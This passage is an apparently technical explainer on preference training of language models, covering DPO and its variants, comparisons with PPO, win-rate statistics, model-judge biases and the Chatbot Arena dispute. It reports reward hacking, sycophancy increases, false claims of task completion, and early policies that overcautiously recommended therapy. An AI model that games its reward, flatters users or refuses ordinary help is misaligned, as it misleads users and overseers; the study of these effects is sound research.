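Researchers need to monitor the KL divergence even when β is fixed. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β and different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences, which made them hard to compare. In some experiments they therefore chose a target divergence and adjusted β automatically. β rose by up to 2% per update when the divergence was above the target and fell by up to 2% when it was below.

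Response length can change during reinforcement learning for several reasons. The reward model may have learned that raters like long answers, which favors longer responses. The KL penalty can instead favor shorter ones, because it is summed over tokens and is usually larger for long responses. Many versions of PPO and GRPO also divide each response's loss by its length. A bad response of 400 tokens is then penalized only a quarter as much per token as an equally bad one of 100 tokens, so training does less to discourage long bad responses.

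Some measures are misleading by themselves. In the Llama dialogue experiments, PPO had the highest score for varied wording, 0.34 compared with 0.10 for leave-one-out with four responses. The score was high because its 16-token replies had little room to repeat words. PPO's model was also worse at predicting the replies that people had preferred, with a perplexity of 40.4 compared with 27.6 (lower is better). Reading a few dozen responses would have revealed the problem immediately, and developers should do this regularly during any run.

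Some training failures are easier to spot than others, such as divergence when the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, is too high. In OpenAI's tests on the smaller InstructGPT models, every run with a learning rate above about 0.000008 diverged unless it also included pretraining text.

### Mixing in pretraining text

OpenAI added pretraining text because reinforcement learning had made its models worse at other tasks. These are the scores of the 175-billion-parameter models on four standard tests, with a few worked examples in each prompt:

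| Test | GPT-3 | After PPO | After PPO with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (reading comprehension) | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (reading with arithmetic) | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French-to-English translation | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag (choosing the likeliest continuation) | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

PPO may not have caused all of these losses. A model that OpenAI trained only on demonstrations scored 74.1 on HellaSwag, slightly lower than the PPO model.

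To prevent the losses, OpenAI had the policy keep predicting ordinary pretraining text during reinforcement learning. This adds a third term to the objective:

$$\gamma \, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{pretraining text}}\left[\log \pi(x)\right]$$

For each batch, OpenAI calculated the usual PPO gradient and the gradient for predicting the pretraining text, multiplied the second by $\gamma = 27.8$ and added the two. It used eight pretraining examples for every response in the run, which doubled the training time.

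A stronger KL penalty didn't work as well as mixing in pretraining text. On the 1.3-billion-parameter model, OpenAI raised β to 2, a hundred times its usual value, and the reading scores still didn't fully recover, while the reward dropped significantly. This is probably because the penalty applies only to responses to the prompts used in the run. If few of those prompts ask for a translation, the policy can get worse at translating with little penalty. Pretraining text covers a much wider range of skills.

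Raters liked the models about equally with and without the pretraining text, but including it reduced truthfulness. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, the share of true answers from the largest model fell from 75.5% to 71.2%. When the prompt also included an instruction to say "I have no comment" unless certain, the share fell from 94% to 61%. Web text contains many of the misconceptions covered by the test, so training on more of it may have brought some of them back.

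## Training on comparisons without a reward model

PPO can need four models at once, and it spends much of its running time generating responses for the reward model to score. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) avoids both problems by training the policy directly on the recorded comparisons, with a loss almost identical to the reward model's. It generates no text during training. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) derives the method from the same objective that PPO maximises.

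### Deriving the loss

The best policy under the KL penalty has a known formula, and solving it for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Reinforcement learning starts with a reward and looks for the best policy, whereas DPO starts with a policy and works out the reward. Any policy is the best one for some reward, and the formula gives that reward, so a policy can also serve as a reward model. But the formula includes $Z(x)$, which is impractical to calculate.

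The Bradley–Terry model, however, needs only the difference between two scores for the same prompt. Write $y_c$ for the chosen response and $y_r$ for the rejected one, and subtract:

$$r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x) - \beta \log Z(x)$$

$Z$ depends on the prompt but not on the response, so the last two terms cancel. Putting the rest into the Bradley–Terry loss, with the policy in training in place of the optimal one, gives the DPO loss:

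$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)$$

The three moon-landing answers with rewards 0, 1 and 2 provide a check. At β = 1, the optimal policy raised the short answer's probability from 0.2 to 0.53 and cut the technical answer's from 0.5 to 0.18. The logarithms of the ratios of new to old probability are about 0.97 and −1.03. They differ by 2, the same as the gap between the two answers' rewards.

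Comparisons don't determine the constant that a reward model adds to all its scores for a prompt, and $Z$ is part of that constant. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, DPO loses no generality by dropping $Z$, because every reward function differs only by a constant for each prompt from one that a policy can represent.

### What the gradient raises and lowers

The loss is small when the policy has raised the chosen response's probability, relative to the reference model, more than it has raised the rejected response's. Calculating it only requires running both models on the two existing responses and adding up the log-probabilities of each response's tokens.

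If $p$ is the probability that the policy, treated as a reward model, gives to the rater's actual choice, the gradient is

$$\nabla L = -\beta\,(1-p)\left[\nabla \log \pi(y_c \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi(y_r \mid x)\right]$$

Each training step raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. The size of this push is scaled by $1-p$. At the start, the policy and the reference model are the same, so $p$ is 0.5, and the push shrinks as the policy learns to rank the pair correctly. Rafailov and colleagues found that training without this factor could make the model degenerate.

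The loss has a flaw. It depends only on the difference between the changes in the two answers' log-probabilities, so it can fall even when the preferred answer becomes less likely. Let β be 0.1, and suppose training raises the log-probability of the short, correct answer by 2, making it about seven times as likely, and lowers that of the technical one by 1. The margin is 0.1 × (2 + 1) = 0.3, and the loss is −log σ(0.3) = 0.55. If training instead lowers the log-probability of the correct answer by 1, making it about a third as likely, and lowers that of the technical one by 4, the margin is 0.1 × (−1 + 4) = 0.3 and the loss is again 0.55.

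The second outcome can occur even though every step pushes the chosen response's probability up. One network produces both responses, and they usually have a lot in common, so pushing the rejected response's probability down can also lower the chosen one's.

The lost probability must go to other responses, possibly ones that no rater has seen. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) gives an extreme case with three responses and a single comparison, in which a rater prefers the first to the second. A policy that writes the first response 10% of the time, the third 90% of the time and never the second has the lowest possible DPO loss, even if the reference model never writes the third. Reinforcement learning wouldn't produce this policy, because its KL penalty applies to whatever the policy writes. In a less contrived simulation with eight possible responses,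 DPO raised the probability of one response that appeared in no comparison from 0.11 to 0.23.

### How far the chosen response can fall

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call the effect *likelihood displacement* and show that it can occur without long responses or a large dataset. They trained three small models, each on one prompt at a time, to prefer one single-token answer over another. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and the probability of "Yes" rose.

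They explain this by looking at the vectors that a model uses to represent tokens. A training step favours tokens whose vectors point in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected one's. If the two tokens mean nearly the same thing, the subtraction removes much of what they share, and the remainder can point towards tokens with an unrelated or even opposite meaning.

The same thing happened with full responses. Razin and colleagues took Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused most unsafe requests, and tried to make them refuse more using DPO. Each model wrote two responses to every prompt, and refusals counted as better. For over 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, so one refusal had to be labeled the rejected response. Gemma's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama's fell from 74.4% to 33.4%.

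Keeping only the 5% of pairs whose responses differed most in the model's internal representations prevented the fall and raised refusal rates. Adding an SFT term, which directly rewards the policy for writing the chosen response, also prevented the fall but raised refusal rates less. The number of words the two responses shared predicted poorly which pairs caused problems.

This failure is serious, but the setting made it likely, since the models started out refusing and most pairs contrasted two refusals. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that the probabilities of both chosen and rejected responses dropped sharply on held-out comparisons too, and also links the drop to pairs with similar responses. In ordinary chat training, the probability often moves to other good answers, which would explain why DPO has improved so many models despite the drop. Developers can detect it by plotting the log-probability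 of the chosen responses next to the loss.

### Controlled comparisons with PPO

Rafailov and colleagues ran the first comparisons of DPO and PPO in 2023, on models with up to 6 billion parameters. On Reddit summaries, GPT-4 preferred DPO's output to the human-written reference 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO. People comparing the two methods directly chose DPO's summaries 58% of the time. PPO's quality also dropped much faster as sampling became more random. For dialogue, they had no working PPO baseline because the public PPO model they tried did no better than its base model.

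Better-tuned PPO reverses the result. Xu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 with each method on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. GPT-4 preferred PPO's replies 42% of the time and DPO's 30%, and judged the rest ties. The gap was far larger on CodeContests, a competitive programming benchmark, where a 34-billion-parameter Code Llama solved 15.2% of problems after SFT, 22.4% after PPO and none after DPO, when it wrote meaningless snippets. PPO had a better source of information here because its training ran the model's own programs against tests, while DPO used a fixed set of correct and incorrect programs.

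The same experiments show how much PPO depends on its settings. With a batch size of 64 and no normalisation of the advantages, PPO cut the model's success rate on introductory problems in APPS, another programming benchmark, from 38.6% to 18.0%. Normalising the advantages, enlarging the batch and slowly updating the reference model raised the rate to 44.4%. A team without time to find such settings could easily conclude that DPO is better.

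The fairest test of DPO against PPO is probably *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, by Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024). They trained the same 13-billion-parameter model, Tülu 2, with both methods, using identical comparisons from each of five datasets. PPO averaged 0.7 points higher over 11 benchmarks. It was ahead by 2.9 points on coding, 2.3 on safety and 1.3 on reasoning, and behind by 2.5 on truthfulness. The choice of data mattered much more than the choice of algorithm. DPO models trained on 14 different datasets averaged between 51.5 and 61.0, while the starting model averaged 56.8.

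PPO's gain of less than a point over DPO requires an extra reward model, a value model and constant generation of responses during training. Ivison and colleagues still recommend PPO for the best results, preferably with a large reward model. With a 70-billion-parameter reward model, PPO averaged 62.8, compared with 61.0 for the best DPO model.

### Using fresh responses

These comparisons change two things at once, because PPO uses a different loss from DPO and also learns from responses the current policy has just generated. DPO can use fresh responses too. The policy generates several answers to a prompt, a reward model scores them, and the best and worst become a new pair. *Iterative* DPO does this in a few large rounds, while *online* DPO does it at every update. Both usually use a reward model, so they lose one of DPO's main advantages.

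Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, separated the two factors at Meta. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on real chatbot prompts, varying how many updates passed before the model that generates responses received the latest weights. They also trained it with GRPO, without dividing by the standard deviation:

| Training | AlpacaEval win rate (GPT-4 judge) | Arena-Hard score (GPT-4o judge) |
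|---|---|---|
| None | 27.3% | 27.8 |
| DPO, responses generated once | 53.2% | 38.2 |
| DPO, new weights every 10 updates | 81.6% | 43.0 |
| DPO, new weights every 5 updates | 78.7% | 49.8 |
| DPO, new weights every update | 83.1% | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 75.2% | 54.3 |

With fresh responses, DPO gained 30 points on AlpacaEval without any change to its loss. It beat GRPO on one test and trailed it on the other, so neither is clearly better. On the Math500 problems, where an automatic check replaced the reward model, DPO reached 53.7% with old responses. Fully online DPO and GRPO reached about 58% to 59%, and DPO did just as well when the model generating the responses received new weights only every 100 updates. Generation can then run in large parallel batches instead of holding up every step. These results are automatic judgements of one small model, and the reward model that supplied the training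 signal was also used to choose which version of each chat model to test.

Fresh responses help partly because DPO works badly when the policy and the data don't match. Xu and colleagues applied it to a safety dataset whose responses differed from their model's own, and only 55.4% of the resulting answers were safe. Fine-tuning the model on the dataset's safe responses before DPO raised this to 71.8%. Generating new responses and labelling them with a reward model raised it to 99.7% after two rounds. Helpfulness didn't improve over those rounds, though, and PPO's answers were much more helpful and about as safe.

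Iterative DPO also failed on programming, leaving the 34-billion-parameter Code Llama worse than it was after SFT. That doesn't fit well with Meta's mathematics results. The model often couldn't write any correct program for a hard problem, so the researchers used a solution from the dataset as the chosen response. This brought back the mismatch, which may explain the failure.

### Single labels and no reference model

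DPO has many variants. Two from 2024 are instructive because each removes something that DPO seems to need.

Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO) removes the pairing. Each training example is one response with a label, good or bad, such as a user's thumbs-up. Let $\hat r = \beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ be the response's reward according to the policy, and let $z$ be an estimate of the average $\hat r$ over the policy's own responses. The loss is

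$$1 - \sigma(\hat r - z) \ \text{ for a good response}, \qquad 1 - \sigma(z - \hat r) \ \text{ for a bad one}$$

The average replaces the rejected response as the point of comparison, similar to a baseline in reinforcement learning. Developers can weight the two kinds of example differently if they have far more of one than the other.

KTO also differs from DPO in how it handles surprising labels. If a pair has a margin of −5, DPO's push is at 99% of its maximum. If a response labelled good is 5 below the average, KTO's push is at less than 3% of its maximum. This protects the policy from wrong labels, but the policy also learns little from good responses to which it assigns very low probability. KTO doesn't obviously prevent likelihoods from falling. In the worked example, with $z$ at zero, its total loss is almost the same whether the chosen response becomes more likely (0.925) or both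 responses become less likely (0.926).

SimPO removes the reference model and scores a response by its average log-probability per token:

$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_c|} \log \pi(y_c \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_r|} \log \pi(y_r \mid x) - \gamma\right)$$

$|y|$ is the response's length in tokens, and $\gamma$ is a margin by which the chosen response should score higher than the rejected one. Without the division by length, the objective would favour short answers. At an average log-probability of −1 per token, a 20-token answer totals −20 and a 60-token answer −60. In DPO, the reference model also offsets this bias, because its totals vary with length too.

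SimPO also directly trains the likelihood that the model uses to generate text. Under DPO, a chosen response can have the higher reward and still be less likely than the rejected one, if the reference model strongly favoured the rejected one. But only small updates and early stopping keep SimPO's policy close to its starting point. Its loss still depends only on the difference between the two responses' scores, so the chosen response can become less likely during training, and Razin and colleagues extend their analysis of this problem to SimPO. Ivison and colleagues noted in 2024 that comparisons of DPO's variants had mostly found similar performance, so the kind of feedback available is a better reason to choose one than a benchmark score.

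### Choosing a method

Offline DPO suits a team with a good set of comparisons and limited hardware, especially if the team first fine-tunes the model on the chosen responses. It also suits tasks where each attempt is expensive. *OffSeeker* (2026) describes a research agent trained with offline DPO to avoid the cost of online reinforcement learning. Its developers had the agent attempt each task several times and paired the two best attempts with the two worst, which produced about 21,000 pairs. KTO is the natural choice for thumbs-up and thumbs-down data.

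A team that can generate and score responses throughout training should do so. If it does, the choice between DPO and GRPO seems to matter little for chat. For code and other tasks with automatic checks, reinforcement learning has the stronger record.

Several open models combine the methods, in different orders. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) and *Olmo 3* (2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, apply DPO after SFT and before reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Olmo 3's developers built pairs with a large gap in quality. For 125,000 of them, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote the chosen response and a 0.6-billion-parameter one wrote the rejected response. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that DPO more than doubled the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model's rate of sycophantic agreement.

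Other developers use DPO after reinforcement learning, to adjust how the model talks once it can reason. *Ministral 3* (2026), on small models from the French company Mistral, describes a final stage of online DPO in which the reward model scores the answer with the reasoning removed. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026), from a Swiss project, describes using fresh pairs for the 8-billion-parameter model and a mixture of old and fresh pairs for the 70-billion-parameter one. These teams all chose DPO, so their reports don't show how common it is. DeepSeek R1 learned from preferences through reinforcement learning instead.

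## Measuring whether the training helped

Developers test whether training has improved a policy's answers by giving the policy and another model the same new prompts and asking judges which answers they prefer.

### A blind comparison and its margin of error

The test prompts have to be new to both the policy and the reward model. One customer may send many similar requests, so a random split can put similar prompts in both the training and test sets. OpenAI therefore tested InstructGPT on requests from customers whose data wasn't used to train it.

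Both models answer each prompt, and the judge sees the two answers in random order, without the models' names. A judge who knows which model is new may favour it, and a judge who tends to pick the first answer would favour whichever model always came first.

The *win rate* is the share of comparisons that a model wins. Suppose the new model wins 275 out of 500, or 55%. The 95% interval is

$$0.55 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.55 \times 0.45}{500}} = 0.55 \pm 0.044$$

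or about 50.6% to 59.4%. The new model is probably better, but its advantage could be anything from trivial to substantial. Narrowing the margin to 2 points would take about 2,400 comparisons.

This formula is valid only if the comparisons are independent. If the 500 judgements cover only 100 prompts, with five raters for each, judgements of the same prompt tend to agree. If the correlation between them is 0.3, the 500 judgements provide as much information as about 227 independent ones. The interval then widens to between 48.5% and 61.5%, which includes 50%, the value for no improvement.

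The win rate also depends on how developers count ties. A model with 40% wins, 30% losses and 30% ties has a win rate of 55% if they count a tie as half a win, and about 57% if they drop ties.

Judges' mistakes also make a win rate differ from the share of prompts on which a model is better. If judges pick the better answer 84% of the time, which is the most optimistic reading of 73% agreement between raters, a model that is better on 60% of prompts wins only about 57% of comparisons.

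### Summaries of Reddit posts and news

In Stiennon and colleagues' experiments, raters compared models' summaries of Reddit posts with those the posters had written. Raters preferred the summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger, trained only to imitate the human summaries, the figure was 43%.

The human summaries were not very hard to beat. When raters scored summaries out of seven, only 23% of the human ones got full marks, compared with 45% of those from the 6.7-billion-parameter feedback model and 20% of those from the imitation model of the same size. The feedback model also did better on accuracy, coherence and especially coverage, which is how much of the post's important information a summary includes.

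The feedback models had learned to write longer summaries, which can cover more. Adjusting for length lowered their win rates by about 5 points, leaving the larger model at about 65%. Length explained about a third of that model's lead over the imitation model.

The researchers then tested the models on news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, without further training. The larger feedback model did almost as well as a model of the same size trained on news summaries, though its summaries used about half as many tokens. This suggests that it had learned something general about summarising. The news test has its own weakness, however, because raters preferred an article's first three sentences to its reference summary.

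The experiment lacks an important baseline, a model trained on an equivalent amount of good demonstrations. Raters spent thousands of hours on the training comparisons, and the team couldn't collect both. The experiment therefore shows that the comparisons improved the model, but not that they were a better use of the raters' time than writing summaries for it to imitate.

### InstructGPT against GPT-3

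Ouyang and colleagues found that raters preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The largest InstructGPT beat GPT-3 85% of the time, give or take 3 points. Its win rate fell to 71% when GPT-3 was given a prompt designed to make it follow instructions. Two of the researchers had spent an hour each looking for such a prompt, so a little work on prompting GPT-3 removed a good part of the gap.

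OpenAI checked two other ways the test might have been unfair. The customers had written their prompts for earlier versions of InstructGPT, so OpenAI repeated the comparison with prompts people had sent to GPT-3, and the results hardly changed. The raters it had hired without screening, who had produced none of the training data, preferred InstructGPT about as often as the original raters did, so the model hadn't just learned the preferences of one group.

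Results were more mixed on measures other than preference. On tasks where the answer should come entirely from a supplied text, InstructGPT invented information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. InstructGPT gave true and informative answers to TruthfulQA's questions about twice as often as GPT-3, although the smallest version did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size. It produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful language, but no fewer when the prompt gave no such instruction, and far more when the prompt asked for toxic language. Two tests of social bias showed no improvement. Most of these results are consistent with the training having made the model better at following instructions, including harmful ones.

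Training a model on human preferences can weaken its other skills, which researchers call an *alignment tax*. InstructGPT got worse at reading comprehension and translation, although OpenAI reversed most of the losses by mixing in pretraining text. A test on customers' prompts wouldn't have revealed these losses, but standard tests can't replace those prompts. Ouyang and colleagues point out that standard tests concentrate on tasks like classification and question answering, which made up only about 18% of what customers asked for.

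### Helpfulness, harmlessness and model size

Anthropic tested helpfulness and harmlessness separately. Bai and colleagues report that a policy trained only to be helpful was much easier to provoke into harmful answers than one trained to be both helpful and harmless. Some earlier policies were too cautious, and recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Their harmlessness scores were already near the top of the range in the reward model's training data, while their helpfulness scores still had room to rise. Training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly fixed this. A single average score could have hidden the problem, because gains in harmlessness would have offset the lack of progress in helpfulness.

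The effect of RLHF on other skills depended on the size of the model. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic used seven standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and language. Small models got worse after RLHF, while those with 13 and 52 billion parameters improved when the prompt contained no worked examples and stayed about the same when it did. Their conclusion that large models have essentially no alignment tax is limited to these tests. OpenAI's much larger model did get worse, but mostly on tests that Anthropic didn't use, such as translation and reading comprehension.

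RLHF also improved the programming scores of Anthropic's larger code models, even though the feedback contained hardly any code. But adding a few examples to the original model's prompt worked slightly better, so the training probably made existing skills easier to bring out.

Anthropic also hired professional writers to play the assistant. Raters preferred the model's replies to the writers' about 57% of the time, but Bai and colleagues say this may not represent performance on real tasks.

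### Model judges

Human comparisons are slow, so many newer win rates, including most in the comparisons of DPO and PPO, come from a language model judge. Older automatic measures stopped being useful as models improved. Stiennon and colleagues found that ROUGE agreed with raters on about 57% of pairs of summaries from imitation models, but on about 50%, no better than chance, of pairs from a model trained with feedback.

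Model judges have biases of their own. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tested five of them on pairs of answers that an unbiased judge should call a tie. One set of pairs had the same content with and without Markdown formatting, such as headings and bullet points. Another compared an answer with a padded version almost three times as long. The scores below are the share of verdicts for the formatted or longer answer minus the share for the other one, so zero means no bias:

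| Judge | Formatted over plain | Longer over shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

Judges could prefer formatted answers partly because they are easier to read. Two people judged 30 of the formatting pairs and chose the formatted answer 57% of the time on average, while every model judge except GPT-4o chose it at least 73% of the time. The samples are small and the models are no longer current, so the exact scores matter less than how much the judges differ. A developer who switches judges could get a different winner from the same answers.

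The order of the answers made almost no difference to these five judges, although it had been a well-known problem with earlier ones. But *MM-JudgeBias* (2026), which studied judges that handle images as well as text, found that some still changed their verdicts when the order changed, and that answer length had an even stronger effect. Judges in that study also favoured their own answers, as GPT-4 does. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends using a judge from a different model family to avoid this bias, and warns that judges reward a confident tone even when the answer is wrong.

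Better judging procedures increase agreement with humans. Soumik had each judge score five criteria and explain its reasoning, then repeat this with the answers in the opposite order. If the two verdicts differed, the result was a tie. This raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement by 11.5 points, to 69.5%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 7.5 points, to 71.0%, the highest in the study. That is close to the 73% agreement between human raters in OpenAI's work, but Soumik counted ties as a third possible answer, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

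A model judge can also be consistent without matching people. Many automatic tests compare every model with one fixed opponent. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) lists the results for 12 such opponents. The resulting rankings had a Kendall's tau of 0.91 to 0.96 with the ranking from a fuller set of automatic comparisons, but only 0.43 to 0.54 with the ranking from human votes on Chatbot Arena. A tau of 0.5 means that two rankings put 75% of pairs of models in the same order. So a model judge is useful for quickly screening many versions of a policy, but a decision that depends on what people prefer still needs human judgments.

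### Correcting for length and formatting

Developers can also adjust for style after collecting the verdicts. The usual method adds a style term to the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\big(r_A - r_B + w\,(s_A - s_B)\big)$$

Here $r$ is a model's score, $s$ is a measure of style, such as an answer's length or its number of headings, and $w$ is how much that style affects judges across all the comparisons. Suppose a new model wins 60% of the time, a lead of 0.41 points, and 0.25 points of that lead come from its extra length. The corrected lead is 0.16 points, or a win rate of 54%. The automatic test AlpacaEval reports a length-controlled win rate based on a similar idea, and Chatbot Arena has used this kind of correction for both length and formatting.

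The correction estimates which model would win if the answers looked alike, which isn't always what a developer wants to know. Stiennon and colleagues' longer summaries covered more of the posts, and a table can be the best answer to a question about prices. If good answers tend to be longer because they contain more, the correction removes some real quality. Reporting both the raw and corrected win rates at least shows how much the result depends on style.

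### Public votes on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena and now Arena, began in 2023 as a research project at Berkeley. Visitors vote on two answers to their own prompt before the site reveals the models' names. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model and reports them on the Elo scale used in chess. A lead of 100 points corresponds to a win rate of 64%, and a lead of 11 points to 51.6%.

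Voters bring their own questions, so developers can't simply memorise the answers. But the voters are self-selected, and most votes come without an explanation. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) argues that rankings of this kind favour answers that seem helpful, and that they do little to enforce accuracy, honesty or safety.

The order at the top of the ranking can also depend on very few votes. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) shows that removing 0.003% of the votes can be enough to change it. They have to be exactly the right votes, so this doesn't mean the whole ranking is noise, but first place is weak evidence that a model is better when the top two scores are nearly equal. The same paper describes research in which a few hundred planted votes, out of 1.7 million, significantly changed the top rankings.

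Voters' standards change over time as well. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed 1.26 million Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024, all on fixed model versions. For the same pair of models, the share of voters who said both answers were bad rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In 14 pairs with many votes in both years, it rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. The rise also appeared among votes from the same internet address, so a change in who was voting can't fully explain it. It also persisted after controls for the language, content and difficulty of the prompts.

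The stronger model's share of decisive votes showed no trend in 2024. Comparisons were therefore much more stable than judgments of whether an answer was acceptable. A developer who sees approval ratings fall from one year to the next can't conclude that the model got worse. Developers can correct for changing standards by including an old, unchanged model in every round of testing. When Chen and colleagues used votes on other fixed models to estimate how much standards had changed each month, the average upward trend for a model fell from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

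### The dispute over private testing

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) criticized Arena's procedures, drawing on data from 2 million votes and 243 models. It reported that a few companies could test many unreleased versions privately and publish only the best result. Meta had tested 27 versions in one month before releasing Llama 4.

The highest of many scores tends to be inflated, even if every version is equally good. With 1,000 votes each, a version's score has a standard error of about 11 points, and the highest-scoring of 27 identical versions would on average score about 22 points too high. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* put the effect at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and said that it disappears as new votes arrive. It also objected that the figure of more than 100 points in *The Leaderboard Illusion* came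 from a simulation with an arbitrary spread of scores.

LMArena is right that new votes will correct for luck, but if one of the 27 versions leads because it is chattier and voters like that, it will stay ahead however many new votes come in. LMArena answered that helping developers find their best models is a good thing, but this defense holds only to the extent that the version voters like most is also the best one.

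The two sides also disagreed about access to data. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of the data from the site, and that fully open-source models had received 8.9%. LMArena replied that open models made up 40.9%. Most of this gap comes from different definitions of "open", since Singh and colleagues' own figure rises to 38.6% when models with downloadable weights are included.

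Arena data may be valuable for training. In one experiment by Singh and colleagues, raising its share of a model's training mix from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on ArenaHard from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena pointed out that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 prompts with a model as the judge, so the result doesn't show that the model would have gained as much with human voters. Both sides had a stake in the dispute, since many of the paper's authors worked at Cohere, which had submitted models to the site, and LMArena was defending its own product.

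Arena has since changed some of its rules. Under its policy of April 30, 2026, it marks a privately tested model's score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive after the model's release, and it must publish a list of retired models. But developers may still test several versions privately and withdraw them, and they receive conversation data from those tests. Singh and colleagues had asked for a ban on withdrawing scores and a limit on private versions, perhaps three at a time.

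Arena now also sells evaluations to the developers it ranks. The Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026) reported in *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* that Arena was worth $3.1 billion in October and had reached $100 million in annualised revenue in June. These sales are a good reason to want its votes and methods open to outside inspection, though they don't prove bias. Arena publishes its ranking code and a fraction of its data.

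### Failures that a win rate can hide

Even a fair vote can miss a failure if the judges overlook the same problems as the people whose preferences trained the model. Suppose training makes every answer friendlier, which wins 60% of comparisons when nothing else differs, but also adds a factual error to one answer in ten. If judges notice a third of these errors and always vote against the answers containing them, the new model still wins 58% of the time. A narrow confidence interval around that figure would be strong evidence that people prefer the new model, even though it is less accurate.

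InstructGPT had a milder version of this problem. When a user asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that the result was impossible to predict accurately and listed the factors involved. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the model hedges like this partly because they told raters to reward humility about what it knows. Raters who follow the same instructions in an evaluation might well reward such hedging again.

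These failures are easier to find with checks that don't depend on preference. A test with known answers would catch the added errors, as would a fact-checker with sources and enough time. Bai and colleagues used written pairs with an agreed better answer, and their reward model scored that answer higher in 86% of them. The three pairs it got wrong by the widest margins all involved honesty. In the worst, it scored a polished explanation of US presidential elections that gave the wrong number of electors far above an admission of not knowing.

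Evaluators can also look separately at cases where appearance and accuracy conflict. *DSArena* (2026), which has people vote between pairs of data analysis reports, tests three model judges on 500 of those comparisons. It separates out the pairs in which one report has better figures and the other is more correct, because an overall agreement rate could hide the fact that a judge usually prefers the report with better figures. Arena has added a ranking based on specific faults, including actions that the user didn't ask for and false claims to have finished a task.

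A cheaper check is to score the policy with a second reward model that wasn't used to train it. Anthropic split its comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half and used only one of them to train the policy. The two gave similar scores up to about 150,000 training samples. After that, the reward model used in training gave higher scores than the other one. This check detects a policy that is exploiting the quirks of one reward model, but it can't detect mistakes the raters shared, because both halves came from the same raters. Anthropic also had people compare versions of the policy from different points in a training run. They judged that the policy improved, but by less than the reward model's scores predicted.

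## When the score rises and quality falls

The scores from Anthropic's two reward models diverged because the policy was learning to exploit the errors of one of them. A reward model can be right on average about the responses in its training data and still score a few responses far too highly. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more common whether or not they deserve their scores, so over a long run the policy finds these overrated responses and produces them more often. Researchers call this exploitation of a reward's errors *reward hacking*. *Overoptimisation* means raising the reward model's score past the point where real quality stops rising.

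Random error alone would not make quality fall. Suppose a response's score is its true quality plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed with the same spread. A response that scores 2 points above average is then, on average, 1 point better in quality, and error accounts for the other point. Training would improve quality by half as much as it raises the score, but higher-scoring responses would still be better on average.

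Quality falls only if the reward model's errors grow as the responses change. Suppose raters compared answers of 50 to 200 words, and the longer ones usually explained more. The reward model could reasonably learn that longer is better. Training then moves the policy to 800-word answers, and the score keeps rising even though the answers are too long to hold the attention of a six-year-old who asked about the moon landing.

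### A reward model in place of the raters

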